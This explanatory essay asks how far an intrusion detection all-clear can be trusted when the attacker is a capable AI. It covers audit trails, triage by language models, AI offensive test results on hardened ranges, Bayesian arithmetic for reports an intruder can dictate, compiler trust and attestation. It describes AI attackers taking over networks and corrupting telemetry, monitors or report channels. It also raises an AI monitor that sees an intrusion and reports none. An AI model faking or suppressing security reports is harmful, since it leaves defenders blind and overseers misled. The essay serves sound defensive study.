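# Trusting intrusion detection when the attacker is a more capable AI

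## Intrusion detection and an attacker who may write its reports

An intrusion detection system is software or equipment that monitors a computer or network and reports signs of a break-in. Unlike a firewall, which applies rules to decide which connections may pass, it looks for trouble that has already got through or that started inside. Some products also block what they detect, but people still use the reports to decide whether to shut machines down, call for help or carry on as usual.

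A host sensor runs on the machine it protects and records events such as logins, newly started programs and changes to system files. A network sensor copies the traffic that passes some point, often just behind the firewall, and examines the copy. Encryption hides the contents of much of that traffic, which is one reason to use host sensors as well. But an intruder may gain control of the machine a host sensor runs on. The combined stream of logs and measurements from these sensors is called telemetry, and the monitor is the part of the defence that reads it and decides what to report. The monitor used to be a set of rules backed by people, but is now often an AI model.

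One way to read telemetry is to compare it with a library of known attack patterns, or signatures. The university lecture *Detecting Attacks, Part 2* describes signatures as simple, easy to share and good at catching known attacks, but unable to detect novel ones. Anomaly detection instead builds a model of normal behaviour, usually from past logs, and flags whatever departs from it. It may catch an attack that nobody has catalogued, but it also flags many people who are merely doing something new.

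Either method can raise an alert when there is no intrusion (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a miss). An all-clear is a report that the monitor has found no intrusion, and silence counts as one whenever people take it that way. Most all-clears are silences. For example, the head of a company is rarely told that no intrusion was found that week.

### Anderson's audit trails

The idea goes back to a consultant's report, James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980). The client's computers already kept usage records, mainly for billing, but these audit trails went mostly to data-processing staff, not security officers. Anderson proposed using the same records for security. He assumed that each user's habits fall within measurable ranges, so someone's use of a stolen password would show up as extra or unusual activity on the account.

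One of his examples compares the hours at which a person logs on. Let $A_i$ be the user's usual number of logons in hour $i$ of the day and $B_i$ the number on the day under test. The score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{24} (A_i - B_i)^2$$

Five sample users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. With a cut-off anywhere between 11 and 41, the security officer gets two names to investigate. For other quantities, such as connection time or the amount of data read, Anderson's prototype flagged any session more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. If such a quantity follows a bell curve, about one innocent session in a hundred is flagged by chance, so false alarms were part of the design.

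Dorothy Denning turned this approach into a general model in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her system keeps statistical profiles of how users and programs normally use files and other resources, updates them from audit records, and applies rules that flag departures from them. The model isn't specific to any machine or type of attack, and much of the later work on anomaly detection builds on it.

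Anderson also saw where the method would fail. He ranked inside threats by how hard they are to find in the records. The masquerader, who uses someone else's account, is the easiest. A legitimate user who abuses real permissions is harder, because there may be no extra activity to notice. The clandestine user is the hardest, and Anderson described him as "the little man who isn't there" as far as the audit trail goes. This user has or can seize supervisory control of the machine, and so can keep it from recording what happens.

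He concluded that audit data are only as good as the integrity of their source. He suggested keeping an independent audit trail for each major component, so that an intruder would have to subvert every component along the route to stay out of all the records. He admitted that this would also make more work for whoever had to read them.

### Who reads the alerts

Reading alerts is a large problem even when nobody tampers with them. Big organisations employ a security operations centre, a team that works through alerts around the clock. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, put the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real compromises. In the first stage, triage, an analyst looks at one alert, searches for related activity, and then either passes the alert up for deeper investigation or closes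 it, in which case it may never be reviewed again.

A simulated attack in 2026 showed how much depends on this stage. Testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attacked a government services body and a water operator at the same time. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the water operator quickly detected and blocked the attempts, while the government body failed to act on its alerts. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the water operator's staff took affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the government body, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. The sensors had detected the attack, but managers took the lack of reports as an all-clear. IntelFusions also reports that the testers gained control of the whole Windows domain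 at both organisations during the exercise, despite the water operator's fast detection.

Language models now do some of this triage, and their scores depend heavily on how much of the investigation the test leaves to them. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted real attacks from false alarms with 98% accuracy on one dataset. Tsegai and colleagues point out that this benchmark includes a relevant piece of network traffic with each alert. Their test supplies only the alert, and the model has to search the telemetry for the rest, as an analyst would. On 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, five common ways of organising a model's investigation each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, or about 91.

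These failures matter for all-clears because the models treated an empty search as grounds to dismiss an alert, when it shows only that one particular query found nothing. Four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which the model's searches returned no records. Tsegai and colleagues then built a design in which one agent argues against each proposed decision and another requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Misses fell to 3.1%, about seven alerts, while the share of alerts sent to human analysts rose from between 8.5% and 14.0% to 18.4%. That is a big improvement, but 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scanning of websites early in the attack, so the result is very little evidence about catching an intruder who is already well inside.

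Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a whole detection pipeline in a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with about 415,000 recorded events a day. Canale's main measure is the share of attacks found with no more than ten false alarms a day, because in Canale's view analysts run out of attention long before they run out of computing power. Signatures found 73% of the attacks when allowed 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% when allowed a hundred.

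Of the alerts it received from the detectors, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms but also 31% to 44% of the real attacks. Canale got better results by having fixed rules decide beforehand which alerts the model may close. The complete system kept 61% of the attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. It detected 17% of attacks of types that weren't used in tuning, which is the most worrying of these figures if the attacker is good at inventing new ones. Canale regards the simulation's positive results as best cases, because every layer of the simulated network keeps logs and layers of real networks often don't.

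### Hours that the defender used to have

For a long time defenders could assume that an intruder was a person. In June 2010 the security researcher Michal Zalewski wrote that the attackers to fear most are "just humans, and have to learn about the intricacies of your networks". Finding out which machines matter takes them hours, he argued, and those hours may let an alert defender recover before an incident becomes a disaster. The next month dave (2010) replied on the security mailing list Dailydave, in *AI is a good problem to have*, that if this work takes an experienced hacker hours, the obvious next step for hackers is to build AIs that do it faster and better.

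He was half joking. About fifteen years later, Anthropic described a campaign in which an AI model ran most of the intrusion. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic assessed that the group behind it was Chinese state-sponsored. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular, calls it the first publicly documented case of a state-backed campaign with a frontier model as a core operator.

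Zalewski's assumption also supported another that he did not spell out, that an intruder who is still learning the network probably does not yet control the machines that keep its records, let alone the monitor. An all-clear from the first hours of an intrusion could still be wrong, but the defender could assume that the attacker had not faked it. The faster an attacker learns, the sooner that assumption becomes unsafe.

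### Where the attacker stands

If the attacker is an AI at least as capable as whatever monitors the telemetry, the reliability of an all-clear depends on how much of the defence the attacker has gained access to.

The attacker may be outside everything the monitor uses. The sensors then record the attacker's activity accurately, the monitor runs the software its owner installed, and the report is sent without tampering. The monitor can still give a false all-clear because the activity looks ordinary or fits no known pattern. The triage tests above count misses of this kind.

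An attacker on the machines that supply the data is in a stronger position, because the monitor then reasons from records that the attacker may have chosen. Anderson's clandestine user is in this position. A better monitor is of limited help, since if the altered records are fully consistent with an uneventful day, even the best monitor should conclude that the day was uneventful. Detecting the attack then requires records that the attacker does not control, or some sign that the records have changed.

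An attacker that gets further in may reach the monitor itself, or the channel that carries its report to the person who will act on it. It then only has to produce one reassuring sentence, or keep an alarming one from arriving, rather than fake a whole day's telemetry. CISA's testers got partway to this position at the government body, where they ended up reading the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them. An attacker that could also alter such messages could change what the defenders believe as well as learn it.

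The questions to put to an all-clear come from following it back along the path it took. Something happened on a machine, a sensor recorded it, a monitor read the record and drew a conclusion, and a message carried the conclusion to a reader. So the reader needs to know:

- Are the data true?
- Was the reading competent and honest?
- Did the report arrive unchanged?

A true report also has to be complete, because a log with a missing entry may contain no false statements. If the monitor is an AI model, its honesty has to be considered separately from its competence. Unlike a fixed rule, a model might recognise an intrusion and report otherwise, either because an attacker has influenced it or because of something in its training.

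If the attacker is outside the system, the only doubt is whether the monitor interprets its data competently. If the attacker controls the machines that record the data, the data are in doubt too. An attacker inside the monitor, or inside the channel that carries its reports, can make an all-clear worthless even if the data are good. These assessments also go out of date, because intruders move. An attacker who was outside on Monday may control a log server by Wednesday, in which case Monday's sound reasons for trusting the monitor no longer apply to Wednesday's report.

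### How capable the attacker is in December 2026

For judging an all-clear, "superhuman" can refer to advantages in skill, speed and number, which can come separately. The attacker need not be unstoppable. A more skilled attacker can find and combine weaknesses that the defenders' own experts have missed. Whoever can run one copy of a model can usually run hundreds, all equally capable and able to work without sleep. OpenAI's agents worked in large numbers when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

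AI models have quickly become more capable at cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Newer models then exceeded the revised trend too.

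In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network was small and weakly defended.

By August, OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the level the company calls "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. In outside tests in September, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for its predecessor,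 GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

The most telling result came on 1 December, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier practice networks, called ranges, contained a weak path for the model to discover, but Zero Energy did not.

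*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range with separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection software on the machines. The model started with a network connection but no domain account. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research domain.

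GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive said he had expected it to hold much longer.

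These figures are better evidence of the attacker's skill, and of how many attacks it could run, than of its speed. An alert team could act within fifteen hours, so defenders of a network like this one still have Zalewski's precious hours. The price matters more, because at $168 a run a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000, and the defender has to withstand all of them.

Zorz reports that AISI attached many qualifications to its results. The models ran with their safeguards off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get them to do. A router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. The network was also small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old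 equipment that real companies accumulate. However, AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve on these results.

The most important qualification for anyone weighing an all-clear is that nobody was monitoring the network. The protection software ran without a security operations centre, and there were no people or AI to respond to an incident. AISI had noted in July 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Success against a network without active defenders does not measure the ability to stay hidden from them. A model that spends fifteen hours testing hypotheses against other people's servers probably leaves a lot in the logs, and a competent team might have caught it early. But the model had no reason to avoid attention, so a noisy run would not show that it can't operate quietly. Defenders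 would most want to know how often such an attack succeeds without anyone acting on an alert, which can't be measured on a network without defenders.

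## How much an all-clear proves

How far to believe a monitor's reports depends on both its accuracy and how common intrusions are. Stefan Axelsson (1999) made this point about alarms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber sick people who test positive by about a hundred to one. Most people guess a much higher figure because they forget how rare the disease is (its base rate), a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

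The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Take the chance of an intrusion before the report arrived and multiply it by the chance that an intrusion would lead to such a report. Then divide by the overall chance of getting such a report, with or without an intrusion. If $I$ stands for an intrusion, $\neg I$ for no intrusion and $R$ for the report, then

$$P(I \mid R) = \frac{P(I)\,P(R \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(R \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(R \mid \neg I)}$$

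where $P(R \mid I)$ means the chance of $R$ given $I$. The report can be an alarm or an all-clear.

### Axelsson's figures for alarms

Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 of the million records relate to an intrusion. He grouped each day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each.

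Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000. The site then gets about one false alarm and two real ones a day, so 66% of alarms are real. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms are real. But if it catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, the site gets a hundred false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than misses, limit how useful an intrusion detection system is.

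In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors gave between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms. He also cited studies of power station and paper mill operators, which suggest that most stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He admitted that his base rates were subjective. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

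Axelsson gave much less attention to the absence of an alarm. He applied the same rule to it and found "no cause for concern", because 99.998% of events are harmless and so nearly every event without an alarm is harmless too. The arithmetic is correct, but it would also hold for an unplugged detector, because the reassurance comes almost entirely from the rarity of intrusions.

It also concerns single events, whereas a manager wants to know about the whole network. Axelsson assumes that two intruders try every day, so on a day without alarms, the detector has missed both. If it detects 70% of intruders and its misses are independent, that would happen about one day in eleven.

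### The same rule applied to silence

An all-clear from a good monitor is useful evidence that a network has no intruder. As an illustration, suppose 1% of 20,000 networks have an intruder today, and each network has a monitor that misses 5% of intrusions and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean networks. The monitors detect 190 of the 200 intrusions and miss 10. Of the 19,800 clean networks, 396 get a false alarm and 19,404 get an all-clear. So 10 of the 19,414 all-clears are wrong, and an all-clear lowers the chance of an intrusion from 1% to about 0.05%.

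Suppose instead that half of the intruders have got far enough in to dictate the report and always choose an all-clear. All 100 of them get one, as do 5 of the other 100, whom the monitors miss as before. That makes 105 wrong all-clears out of 19,509, so an all-clear now lowers the chance of an intrusion only to about 0.54%, ten times the earlier figure. If all 200 intruders can dictate the report, the chance after an all-clear is about 1%, the same as before the report.

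If $c$ is the share of intruders who can dictate the report, and $m$ is the share of the others that the monitor misses, then

$$P(\text{all-clear} \mid I) = c + (1 - c)\,m$$

When $c$ is large, lowering $m$ with a better monitor gains the defender almost nothing. If half of the intruders control what the monitor reports, a monitor that never missed any of the others would lower the chance of an intrusion after an all-clear only from 0.54% to 0.51%.

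Intelligence analysts face the same problem with statements from an opponent. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Richards Heuer's handbook for the CIA, calls evidence diagnostic if it helps decide between possible explanations. Its hypothetical example asks whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. The chapter gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, because he could promise restraint or threaten retaliation whatever he planned to do. It does give weight to more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents, because these are more likely if Iraq is planning something. An all-clear that any intruder could dictate likewise deserves no weight. Heuer also warns analysts not to dismiss deception just because they see no sign of it, since signs of a well-planned deception would be hard to find.

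### Why an alarm keeps more of its value

The same 20,000 networks show how differently control of the report affects alarms and all-clears.

| Share of intruders who can dictate the report | Chance of intrusion after an all-clear | Chance of intrusion after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.54% | 19% |
| 90% | 0.92% | 5% |
| 100% | 1.02% | 0% |

With honest reports, an alarm raises the chance of an intrusion from 1% to 32%. If half of the intruders can dictate the report, an alarm still raises it to 19%, which is ample reason to investigate, but an all-clear loses most of its value. If only a tenth of them can, the risk left after an all-clear still roughly triples, while the value of an alarm barely changes.

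This is because an intruder usually wants to go unnoticed. The table assumes that an intruder who controls the report never raises an alarm, although one might raise a few to waste the analysts' time. Alarms are also easier to check, because they usually name a machine and a time, whereas checking an all-clear properly would mean searching the whole network.

### A month of all-clears

A month of daily all-clears may not settle whether an intruder is present, because the reports may not be independent checks. If they were, three in a row would reduce the chance that an intruder had been there all along to about one in 745,000.

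But an intruder who can dictate Monday's report can probably dictate Tuesday's too. The chance that an intruder gets $n$ all-clears in a row is then $c + (1 - c)\,m^n$, which never falls below $c$. If $c$ is one half, the second all-clear lowers the chance of an intrusion from 0.54% to 0.52%, and further all-clears don't lower it any more.

Further all-clears actually raise the chance of an intrusion. If a clean network has a 2% chance of a false alarm each day, it has only a 55% chance of going thirty days without one. A network whose intruder dictates an all-clear every day is certain to do so, so a month without alarms is slight evidence of such an intruder. After thirty all-clears the chance of an intrusion is back up to 0.92%, and on the 35th day it passes the 1% it started from.

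Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues calculated this effect for several kinds of evidence in *Too good to be true* (2016). In their model of police line-ups, where 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, confidence in the suspect's guilt never reaches 95% and starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses.

Their closest parallel to the all-clear comes from cryptography, where software often has to check that a number is prime. One round of a standard test wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds ought to reduce the risk to $2^{-128}$. However, a stray memory error could make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of such an error, $p_f$, at about $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ for a program that stays in memory for a month. After $k$ rounds, the chance of accepting a bad number is

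$$4^{-k}(1 - p_f) + p_f$$

This is the formula for repeated all-clears, with a memory error in place of the intruder. More rounds can't reduce the risk below $p_f$, which is more than $2^{80}$ times the intended level.

In a blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that the paper has no data on real line-ups and suspected that its result depends heavily on an assumption of independence. The same criticism applies to the perfect month. The rise back to 1% assumes that false alarms arrive at random and that intruders never allow one. If dictated reports contain false alarms as often as honest ones, the chance stays at about 0.5%. The lower limit assumes only that the same intruders can dictate every report.

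How much an instrument's consistency proves also depends on how it fails. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, treat an unreliable instrument as one that gives random readings. Such readings would soon conflict, so a long run of consistent ones suggests that the instrument is reliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* objects that this leaves out systematic bias. A biased instrument can give consistent readings indefinitely, and a monitor under an intruder's control is biased in this way.

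Honest misses also repeat. If the monitor overlooked an intruder on Monday because the intruder's activity looked ordinary, it will probably overlook the same activity on Tuesday. In the break-ins that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder went undetected for 14 days (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers operating inside companies. In such a case, a manager could have received a false all-clear every day for four months.

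### Why the reports cannot reveal who controls them

The value of an all-clear therefore depends heavily on $c$, and the defender can't work out $c$ from the reports. *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping* (Melchior, 2020) describes Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver called Roxanne. When her fuel gauge reads full, she concludes that the tank is full, and from this that the gauge was accurate on that occasion. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable, without ever checking the tank. A security team that counts each quiet day as a correct all-clear makes the same mistake.

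Investigating every alarm would not solve the problem. Suppose analysts do this for the 20,000 networks and find 95 real intrusions behind roughly 490 alarms. They would expect almost exactly this result if 1% of the networks had intruders and half of those intruders could dictate the report, but also if 0.5% had intruders and none could. An all-clear leaves a 0.54% chance of an intrusion in the first case and less than 0.03% in the second, and the analysts cannot tell from the reports which case they are in.

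Statistics on known break-ins help only a little in judging an all-clear. Of the organisations in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 52% first found the evidence themselves, 34% heard from an outside party and 14% heard from the attacker, most often in ransomware cases. These figures leave out every intrusion that nobody has discovered, so they don't give a miss rate. Intruders who control what the detection system reports are especially likely to go undiscovered.

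An all-clear can also prove nothing when no one has interfered with the monitor. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases that the security company handled, lists missing logs among its most common findings. Usually the logs were unavailable, but in a growing number of cases they had expired, and some firewalls kept them for only seven days or even 24 hours by default. A monitor that receives no logs will miss every intrusion, so its all-clear is no better as evidence than one written by the intruder. The defender can at least discover this problem by checking whether the logs arrive.

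### Whether this proves too much

The mere possibility that an intruder controls the report only slightly weakens an all-clear. If 1% of intruders could dictate the report, an all-clear would still lower the chance of an intrusion to about 0.06%, almost as low as if none could. So this argument doesn't discredit every instrument. People can still sensibly rely on a thermometer, even though it could be wrong in a way that its own readings would never reveal.

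An intruder has a strong motive to change the monitor's report and may well have the means. If the monitor runs on machines in a Windows domain like the two that CISA's testers took over, assuming that $c$ is small would be reckless.

Bovens and Hartmann discuss several ways to get good evidence from an instrument that may be unreliable. One is calibration, which means testing the instrument on cases where the answer is already known. For an intrusion detection system, that would be a staged break-in. Staging break-ins is a good way to measure how often the system misses attacks, but it doesn't reliably show whether an intruder controls the system's reports, because such an intruder has no reason to hide somebody else's test.

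A better remedy is a second source that the intruder can't reach. Suppose every intruder can dictate the main report but none can reach the second source, which has the same 5% misses and 2% false alarms. An all-clear from the second source lowers the chance of an intrusion from 1% to about 0.05%, as the honest monitor did. Even if the second source missed 40% of intrusions, its all-clear would lower the chance to 0.41%. That is better than the 0.51% from a monitor that never misses but whose report half of the intruders can dictate. For the same reason, adding more monitors is of limited help if one intruder can dictate all their reports. The defender has to examine how the system is built to find out whether a source is out of reach.

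## What the monitor's report depends on

A manager who reads "no intrusion found" on a dashboard is relying on many machines and programs. The manager's laptop has to display the message it received, and the network has to deliver the message the monitor sent. The monitor runs on a server whose operating system controls the monitor's access to memory, files and the network, so whoever controls that operating system can change what the monitor reads or writes.

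The monitor's report also depends on layers below the operating system. Firmware, the low-level software stored on the machine's chips, starts the server and loads the operating system, and a processor carries out every instruction. The report also depends on the compiler that translated source code, which programmers write and can read, into the executable files the server runs, even if that compiler ran on a different computer years earlier.

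Security engineers call all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold the trusted computing base. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the claim depends on it, whether or not it deserves trust. What the base includes varies with the claim. "The monitor reported no intrusion" relies on everything listed so far, but "there is no intrusion" also relies on the sensors, the machines they run on and the servers that store their logs. In a Windows domain, it also relies on the servers that control the domain, because whoever runs them can usually install software on all the other machines.

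### Anderson's three requirements

James Anderson worked on this problem eight years before his report on audit trails. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them might be working for an enemy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a checkpoint called the reference monitor. Whenever a program requests access to a file, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks a table to see whether the program's user has permission. It can refuse the request, unlike the monitor in an intrusion detection system.

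Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked, so that no request goes around it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

He wrote that any programs exempt from the checks become part of "the security apparatus" and must be tamper-proof and small enough to test. This is the idea behind the trusted computing base. His example was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The whole operating system was therefore part of the apparatus. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

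Anderson had a low opinion of hiring "tiger teams" to break into a system as a way to prove it secure. He knew of no team that had failed, but if one did, he wrote, one could say only that "the security state of the system is unknown".

Most intrusion detection systems fall short of all three requirements. Host sensors are not tamper-proof, and network sensors are not always invoked, because some traffic never passes them. If the monitor is a language model with billions of parameters, it fails the third requirement because nobody can test it completely. A designer who follows Anderson can keep the surrounding parts small, including the programs that deliver telemetry to the model and sign its report, but the verdict will still depend on the model.

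For the reference monitor, Anderson also assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. An attacker who can't get past the monitor may target any of these instead.

### What reading the source code can't establish

Even a small program has to go through a compiler. Anderson's study called for compilers that were certified free of hidden "trap-doors", or whose output somebody could check independently. In his Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why this is so hard.

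Thompson argued in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." An inspector can read a program's source code, but the machine runs the executable, which matches the source only if the compiler translated it faithfully. The inspector can read the compiler's source code too, but an earlier compiler translated that, and the same doubt applies to the earlier one. A corrupted compiler can add instructions that appear in no source code to the programs it translates, including later versions of itself. Thompson had demonstrated this at Bell Labs.

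He added that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, and that such faults become harder to detect at lower levels. He thought a well-installed fault in microcode, the instructions built into the processor, would be almost impossible to find. Taken literally, his moral rules out trusting any intrusion detection system in use, since no security team writes its own compiler, let alone microcode.

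### Wheeler's reply

There is a way to test a compiler without having written it. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed and formally proved a method that Henry Spencer had suggested in a short online post in 1998. Suppose $A$ is the executable of the compiler under suspicion and $s_A$ is its supposed source code. Its supposed "parent", often an older version of the same compiler, is the one that translated $s_A$ into $A$, and the parent's own source code is $s_P$. The tester also needs a second compiler, $T$, from a different origin. The test has three steps:

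1. Use $T$ to compile $s_P$. This produces a new copy of the parent.
2. Use the new parent to compile $s_A$.
3. Compare the result with $A$, bit by bit.

If $c(s, X)$ stands for the executable that compiler $X$ produces from source code $s$, the test is whether

$$c(s_A,\, c(s_P, T)) = A$$

The new parent will differ from the old one as a file, because two different compilers almost never produce the same executable from the same source code. But both came from $s_P$, so they should behave in the same way and produce identical files when given $s_A$. If $A$ contains something that its source code lacks, the comparison fails, unless the same hidden addition got in through $T$.

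A match proves that the executable corresponds to its source code, but not that the source code is harmless. Somebody still has to read it, and people have written harmful source code that looks innocent. But reading source code is far easier than reading executables, and a match confirms that the reader has the right source code.

The proof has its own assumptions. $T$ may contain hidden code, but none that affects this test, and it must interpret the programming language as $s_P$ requires. The compiler built from $s_P$ must always give the same output for the same input. The computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files must also be free of interference, so Wheeler recommends using an isolated machine rebuilt from trustworthy media.

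Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. The practical difficulties were mostly mundane. A harmless difference, such as a date stored inside the file, can cause a mismatch, and many organisations don't record enough about how they built a program for anyone to rebuild it. Wheeler had trouble reproducing the copy of GCC in Fedora, a version of Linux, even with help from Red Hat, the company behind it.

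Against a very capable attacker, the method's main strength is that anyone can repeat it with another compiler. The attacker has to corrupt $A$ and every compiler that anybody uses to test it, including compilers chosen later or kept secret. The second compiler checks software in the same way that a second source of reports, one the attacker can't reach, checks an all-clear. Wheeler also shows how to extend the test to an operating system and the software that starts it, by treating them together as one large compiler. The test is much harder to apply to chips, because two chips can't be compared the way two files can.

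### Watching a machine from inside or outside

An intruder can also take over correctly built software while it is running, so it matters where the monitor and its sensors run. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes the tradeoff. A sensor on the host provides more information but is exposed to any intruder on the same machine. A network sensor is harder to attack, but activity inside the host can only be guessed from the traffic.

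They proposed a third position, which relies on a virtual machine monitor. This thin layer of software, now usually called a hypervisor, lets one physical computer run several simulated ones. The system to be protected runs inside a simulated computer, and the intrusion detection system runs outside it. From there, the detection system can read the simulated computer's entire memory and intercept some of its operations, while an intruder inside has no direct way to reach the detection system. If the detection software crashes, the hypervisor can suspend the simulated computer until the software restarts, whereas an ordinary sensor that crashes usually leaves its machine running unwatched.

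Memory seen from outside, however, is just numbers. To find the running programs in it, the detection system needs to know how the operating system arranges its data, and an intruder who controls the operating system may be able to change that arrangement. Garfinkel and Rosenblum call this problem fundamental to their approach. The intruder can't reach the monitor itself, but may control the machine that supplies part of its telemetry.

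Having both the machine's own report and a view from outside helps, because a program that is visible from outside but missing from the machine's own list is good evidence of an intruder. In tests against known attack tools, the prototype's "lie detector", which compares the two views, worked especially well because the tools tried to hide running programs. The makers of these tools had not planned for an outside observer, so the tests don't show how a more capable attacker would fare.

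The arrangement depends on the intruder being unable to break out of the simulated computer. Garfinkel and Rosenblum base their confidence on Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyze and test. They point to research hypervisors of about 30,000 lines of code, much simpler than a full operating system, but warn that every monitoring function added to a hypervisor may introduce a new flaw.

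Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, argues for putting an AI defender on the machine itself, for example on a self-driving vehicle, because an intruder may cut off or fake the machine's messages to a remote monitoring centre. He expects the intruder to hunt for this defender and try to destroy it, and he would keep the remote centre as well. The argument is strong for responding to attacks, since a defender on board can act within seconds even when it is cut off from the centre. It is much weaker as a reason to trust an all-clear, which the defender would have to send over the same connection, where the intruder could fake it.

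### Attestation

A reader far away from the server also needs some way to know that it is running the intended monitor. Attestation is signed evidence from hardware of which software a machine has loaded. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, set out the general design. To measure a program here usually means to compute its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. In their example, a machine starts up like this:

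1. The machine runs code from read-only memory, which is very hard to alter.
2. That code measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. It signs the measurement, or stores it where the bootloader can't change it, and only then starts the bootloader.
3. The bootloader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, before starting it. The kernel can do the same for the monitor.
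4. The machine sends the signed measurements to a verifier on another computer.
5. The verifier compares them with a list of expected values and passes its conclusion to whoever has to decide whether to rely on the machine.

The machine takes each program's fingerprint before running it, so a corrupted bootloader can't hide that it is the wrong one. But nothing on the machine measures the first code to run, so the verifier relies on an endorser, typically the manufacturer, to vouch for it.

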